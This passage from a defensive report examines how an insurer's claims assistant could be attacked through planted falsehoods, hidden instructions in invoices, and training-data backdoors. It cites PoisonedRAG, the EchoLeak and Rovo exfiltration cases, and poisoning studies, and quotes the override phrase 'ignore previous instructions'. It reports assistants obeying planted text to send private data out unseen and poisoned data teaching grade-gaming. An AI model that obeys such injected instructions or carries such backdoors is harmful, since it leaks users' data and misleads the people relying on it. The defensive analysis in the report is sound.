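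A fair test would compare four systems built from one model: unchanged, with retrieval, fine-tuned, and with both. If U is the unsafe-answer rate, the extra effect of combining the methods is

(U_both − U_fine-tuned) − (U_retrieval − U_unchanged).

With invented rates of 40%, 20%, 10% and 2%, this is 20 − 8 = 12 points, so retrieval would do 12 points more damage to the fine-tuned model than to the original. That is plausible because a weakened model might make more use of a harmful passage, but the Zephyr result suggests the opposite.

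The insurer could run this comparison on its own assistant. It would need harmful requests related to its business, such as requests for help forging invoices or staging accidents, and an equal number of harmless ones that sound alarming. It should train each fine-tuned version with several random seeds and use at least two judges. Staff should read the answers the judges disagree on.

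## Planted falsehoods and hidden instructions

Refusals can weaken without an attacker, but an attacker can also change a system's answers by planting text in the records it searches or the data it trains on. Security researchers call this poisoning.

A planted falsehood changes the facts in an answer. Suppose a customer writes to the insurer, "Your engineer confirmed on 3 March that the roof damage is covered", although no engineer did. The letter goes into the claim file, and when a handler asks what the engineer concluded, the assistant may answer that the damage is covered.

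A hidden instruction changes what the model does. A garage could send an invoice that includes, in white type, an instruction for any AI system to recommend immediate payment. The handler sees a normal invoice, but the text-extraction software passes the instruction to the model with the rest of the text. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instruction in a document and never uses the assistant.

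A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. Someone who slipped examples into the insurer's training data might teach its model to recommend payment whenever a particular garage's name appears. The model would handle all other claims normally, so ordinary tests would miss the backdoor.

### Two conditions for an attack on a store

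A planted text does nothing while it sits in the store. The search has to retrieve it, and the model then has to act on it:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(acted on | retrieved).

If the search retrieves the planted text for 60% of the relevant questions and the model acts on it in half of those cases, the attack works for 30% of the relevant questions.

The second condition is not always met. In *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解*, a practitioner's article on attacks against retrieval systems, Eric (2026) tested Gemma 4, an open model from Google. In each of five runs, a document with a hidden instruction reached the prompt alongside a refund policy. The model answered the question about refunds correctly and did not follow the instruction in any run, but five runs of one simple attack are little evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

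A large store gives little protection against planted texts. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose a set of questions and a wrong answer to each, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. Their attacker could add texts to the store but could not read it, or query the model or the retriever. When the attacker planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Five earlier kinds of attack each succeeded on less than 70%.

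The five texts made up about 0.0002% of the store. The millions of passages on other subjects hardly matter, because a planted text only has to outrank the few genuine passages that match the question. If the system retrieves five passages, all five can be planted.

The attacker needs to know roughly what people will ask. That is easy for a garage, since a handler will ask about its invoice. The model will also probably repeat the falsehood, since even on public facts the models in *ClashEval* often replaced a correct answer with a document's incorrect one.

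A later attack, described in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), plants only one text per question and still did better than the earlier attacks it was compared with. Other attacks do not depend on the exact question. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cite one that pushes answers about a whole topic towards one side. Its success value was 0.49 with the model Qwen 2.5 and 0.48 with Llama 3.1, on a scale that cannot be compared with Zou and colleagues' 97%.

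The models in these attacks date from early 2025 or before. Newer models may detect more. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, detected every contradiction between passages in *LIT-RAGBench*. But a model can detect a contradiction only if the prompt also contains a genuine passage on the same point.

### Defences against planted falsehoods

Zou and colleagues tried rewording each user's question before the search and filtering out improbable (high-perplexity) passages, but neither was enough. A perplexity filter catches random-looking strings but not a false sentence about an engineer's visit, which is as fluent as a true one. Many other filters also rely on the planted text being odd in some way. Xu and colleagues consider this a general weakness because recent attacks use text that fits the collection.

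Another approach limits how much any one passage can influence the answer. The model answers the question once from each passage separately, and software combines the answers. In the simplest version, they vote. Suppose A passages support the right answer and B support the most popular wrong one. An attacker who replaces m passages can take m votes from the right answer and give them to the wrong one, so the right answer is certain to win only if

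A − m > B + m, or A − B > 2m.

Suppose eight retrieved passages give the April limit of 45 days and two forgotten March copies give 30, so the correct answer leads by six votes. If two planted passages giving 30 days replace two of the correct ones, the correct answer still wins by six votes to four, but three produce a tie.

RobustRAG, a more refined method of this kind, comes with a mathematical guarantee. Its certified accuracy is the share of questions it is guaranteed to answer correctly, whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of passages. According to the survey, this was 69–71% on a multiple-choice test of current events and 31–38% when the model had to write out the answer. These are minimums, so accuracy against a real attack could be higher. The guarantee does not hold if planted passages outnumber genuine ones, as would happen if a search returned five passages and all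 five were PoisonedRAG's texts.

Voting also works better for the manual than for the claim files. If only one page records the engineer's conclusion, that conclusion gets one vote, the same as a false statement that appears on only one page.

A defence can also act before the search, by controlling what enters the store and recording where it came from. Researchers have largely neglected this approach. In the survey, 42 of the 64 papers on attacks describe attacks that begin in the store, but only four of the 56 papers on defences describe defences that begin there. Few of the defences have been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked, so published success rates may be too high.

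The insurer's best first step is probably to control the store. Only a few employees need to edit the manual, and a second person can approve each change. Outsiders will always write much of the claim files, but the software can label each chunk with its author. If the assistant shows "customer's letter, 12 March" beside the statement about the engineer, the handler has a reason to look for the engineer's own report.

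### Why models follow hidden instructions

A database can keep commands separate from data. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types a database command into a field meant for a name, and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever the user types as data.

A language model has no equivalent. It receives the standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved invoice as one sequence of tokens, and computes the next token from all of them. In the notation used earlier, p(y | q, R; θ) contains no rule that R may supply facts but not commands.

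*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant adds hidden instructions to approve the CV, and the model may do so because nothing in its design separates the CV from the recruiter's request.

Developers can put markers around retrieved text and train the model to ignore commands between them. David C writes that this makes attacks harder, but it only makes the model less likely to obey those commands. He also warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

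A low failure rate may not be enough against someone who can keep trying. Suppose a defence stops 99% of hidden instructions, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker who sends 100 different letters then has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance that at least one works. A failed attempt costs a stamp, and unless the insurer looks for failures, nobody notices it.

Companies, as well as criminals, write instructions for other people's AI systems. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company had been prompting agents to provide local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as a measure against abuse and said it would stop using them.

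### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a user's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Security reported a flaw in it, now known as EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send the victim an email. If the victim later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, the search could retrieve the email, and instructions in it could make Copilot send private data to an outside server without the victim clicking on anything.

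According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the attack could reach Outlook email, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats. Aim Security's demonstration got past Copilot's existing filter for hidden instructions and its restrictions on outside links. A detector that works well on known attacks can therefore miss a new one.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). Both agree that an attacker needed no account and that the threat to confidentiality was high. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts effects beyond Copilot and a slight risk to data integrity.

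The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the flaw, and Microsoft said nobody had used it in a real attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, wrote on 11 June, about five months after Aim Security reported the flaw, that the fix was reaching users.

Similar flaws followed. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a command-injection flaw in Copilot from October 2025, again with a severity of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists another from March 2026, which had a severity of 7.1 and required some action by the user. Microsoft fixed both, and neither was known to have been exploited.

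### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an assistant for Atlassian's workplace software, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which a user uploaded a file with a hidden instruction and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo did so, but it also sent tickets and documents to an outside server without asking for approval. When the user reopened the chat, it showed only the suggested changes to the tickets.

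The attack worked even after an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. That setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but not from opening web addresses, and the tool that opened them did not check whether the model had composed an address itself. An insurer that relies on such a setting should test what it blocks.

PromptArmor, a security company, told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May 2026 and published its findings on 5 August, when the attack still worked. The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix as of 8 August. Another company, Varonis, had found that a link could load instructions into Rovo if a signed-in user clicked it. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July. Neither flaw has a CVE number, and neither company reported an attack on a real organisation.

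In both products, the attacker could reach only data that the victim was allowed to read. Permission filters do not prevent this kind of theft, because the assistant retrieves the data on behalf of an authorised user and then sends it to the attacker.

### From a wrong answer to a harmful action

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. The insurer's claims assistant has the first two by design, because it reads private files that contain letters from outsiders. The insurer can remove the third by preventing the assistant from opening web addresses that the model composes and from loading images from outside servers.

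The harm grows with every further tool the assistant can use.

| What the assistant can do | Worst likely result of one obeyed instruction |
|---|---|
| Answer the handler | A wrong recommendation on a claim |
| Open web addresses | The attacker receives any file the handler may read |
| Change claim records | False entries that mislead later answers |
| Call the payments API | Money goes to the attacker |

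David C advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Ordinary software should therefore limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces. He also recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

Under this rule, a model that has read a garage's invoice can't pay it from the insurer's account, because the garage couldn't do so itself. The model could still copy the amount, date and claim number into fixed fields. Ordinary software would check the amount against the approved estimate, and an employee would release the payment. A hidden instruction in the invoice could make the model enter a wrong number, but it couldn't make the model send the money. This process is slower because an assistant that can't act on outside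 documents leaves more work to employees.

David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed calls can be an early warning.

### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

According to the NCSC post, developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, the way they can prevent SQL injection. The post advises organisations to distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to avoid using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

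OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, reached a similar conclusion. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the leaders of OWASP's language model project, who tell developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can do no serious damage.

Their 2026 list, published on 4 August, ranks prompt injection first for the third year in a row. SC Media reports that the ten risks also include data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in embeddings and the databases that store them. According to Cyber Security News, practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and data on 7,714 incidents for about 25%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few recorded incidents involved prompt injection.

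The first-place ranking is therefore better evidence that practitioners expect serious harm than that attacks are already common. Successful thefts may also go unrecorded, because the chat looks normal to the victim in an attack like the one on Rovo.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Fine-tuning on the insurer's own files avoids a live search through outsiders' letters, but an attacker can still try to get examples into the training data. A large, mostly clean training set would dilute a few bad examples if a backdoor needed a fixed share of the data. If that share were 1%, an attacker would have to plant 400 files among 40,000, and 4,000 among 400,000.

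*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this expectation. In this joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each of these documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. The backdoor counted as working if the phrase made the trained model produce gibberish.

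An attack using 250 planted documents worked in models of every size tested, but one using 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and the amount of clean data had little effect. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results when fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well on general tests as models without a backdoor.

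The figure of 250 comes from training models from scratch to produce gibberish. A subtler behaviour or a different training method may need more or fewer examples, so 250 is not a safety limit for the insurer. The useful finding is that adding more claim files does not in itself protect a model.

Further training on clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the language of the answer, at a rate that varied between tests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

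### When clean data strengthen a poison

Clean data in the same training run can help a backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that training a model on another copy's output can transfer such habits. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

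The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so extra training time does not explain the result. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the name always occur together. Clarke and colleagues think the model links German mainly to the task, so German does not appear in answers to ordinary questions, which do not involve lists. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which they think leaves the name as the feature that predicts German.

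They put this into a simple statistical model. Let P be the number of poisoned examples, N the number of clean ones, and s their similarity to the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. With some letters changed, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / [1 + c/P + c/(a + sN)],

where a and c describe how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with P = 5,000 and s = 1:

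- Without clean lists, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03.
- With 100,000 clean lists, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76.

The measured rates were 0% and 72%. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but the close match does not test it because the constants are illustrative. The formula may also explain why unrelated clean data, with s near 0, had no such effect in this experiment.

The effect also occurred with visible content. After training on 600 examples with outdated bird names and the name Michael, Qwen3-8B seldom wrote like someone from the 19th century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with current bird names, it did so in 71.9% of its answers to Michael. In a third experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model following an instruction to game the way its work was graded. Under that instruction, 4.3% of answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned before any training,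 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% when clean examples were added.

These results seem to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data made little difference. One possible reason is that for every harmful request with the trigger and a harmful answer, their fine-tuning data included one without the trigger and with a refusal. With that contrast already in the data, more clean examples may have taught the model little.

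The insurer therefore needs to do more than test each source of training data separately. A batch of letters from one garage could look harmless and produce a harmless model when used alone, yet create a backdoor once the insurer adds similar letters from other garages. The experiments used two small language models and poison that the researchers built, so the risk from real letters is unknown. Removing the names from all examples eliminated the effect in all nine versions of the German test, which suggests that the insurer could mask garages' names and letterheads before training. Clarke and colleagues propose removing such source-specific features but have not tested this as a defence.

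Reading the training examples may not reveal a problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Poisoned stores and poisoned weights compared

| | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Who can insert text | Anyone whose documents reach the store | Anyone whose text or examples reach the training data, and the supplier |
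| When it takes effect | After the next indexing, or at once for an uploaded file | After the next training run |
| How long it lasts | Until somebody removes the text and its copies | Until somebody replaces the weights, though later clean training may weaken it |
| How to find it | Search the store and the logged prompts | Test the model, usually without knowing the trigger |
| How to remove it | Delete the text and update the index | Restore earlier weights and retrain on checked data |

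If the insurer trains a model on its claim files, the same customers and garages can insert text into the training data as well as the retrieval system. The retrieval system is easier to attack, because a single letter can affect its answers the next day, but the attack leaves evidence. Xu and colleagues describe methods that trace a bad answer to the passages responsible. Even without these methods, an employee can read the retrieved passages in the logged prompt.

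A single false sentence is less dangerous to a fine-tuned model, which seldom learns a fact that occurs only once in its training data. Synthetic restatements could remove this protection. If a language model rewrites each document hundreds of times before training, it may repeat the customer's false statement about the engineer just as often, even if only one letter was planted.

Retrieval has less of an advantage in cleaning up if the assistant remembers earlier conversations. The survey describes attacks that plant records in this memory to affect later sessions. Deleting the garage's invoice would then leave the copy in memory, and it could not reverse a payment or recover data that the assistant had already sent.

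A backdoored model is harder to repair, because the insurer may not know which examples caused the behaviour, or even that the behaviour exists. The insurer should keep the original weights, each version of the training file and a record of who supplied each example. If one garage's claims start getting unusual recommendations, the insurer can then retrain the model without that garage's letters and see whether the pattern disappears.
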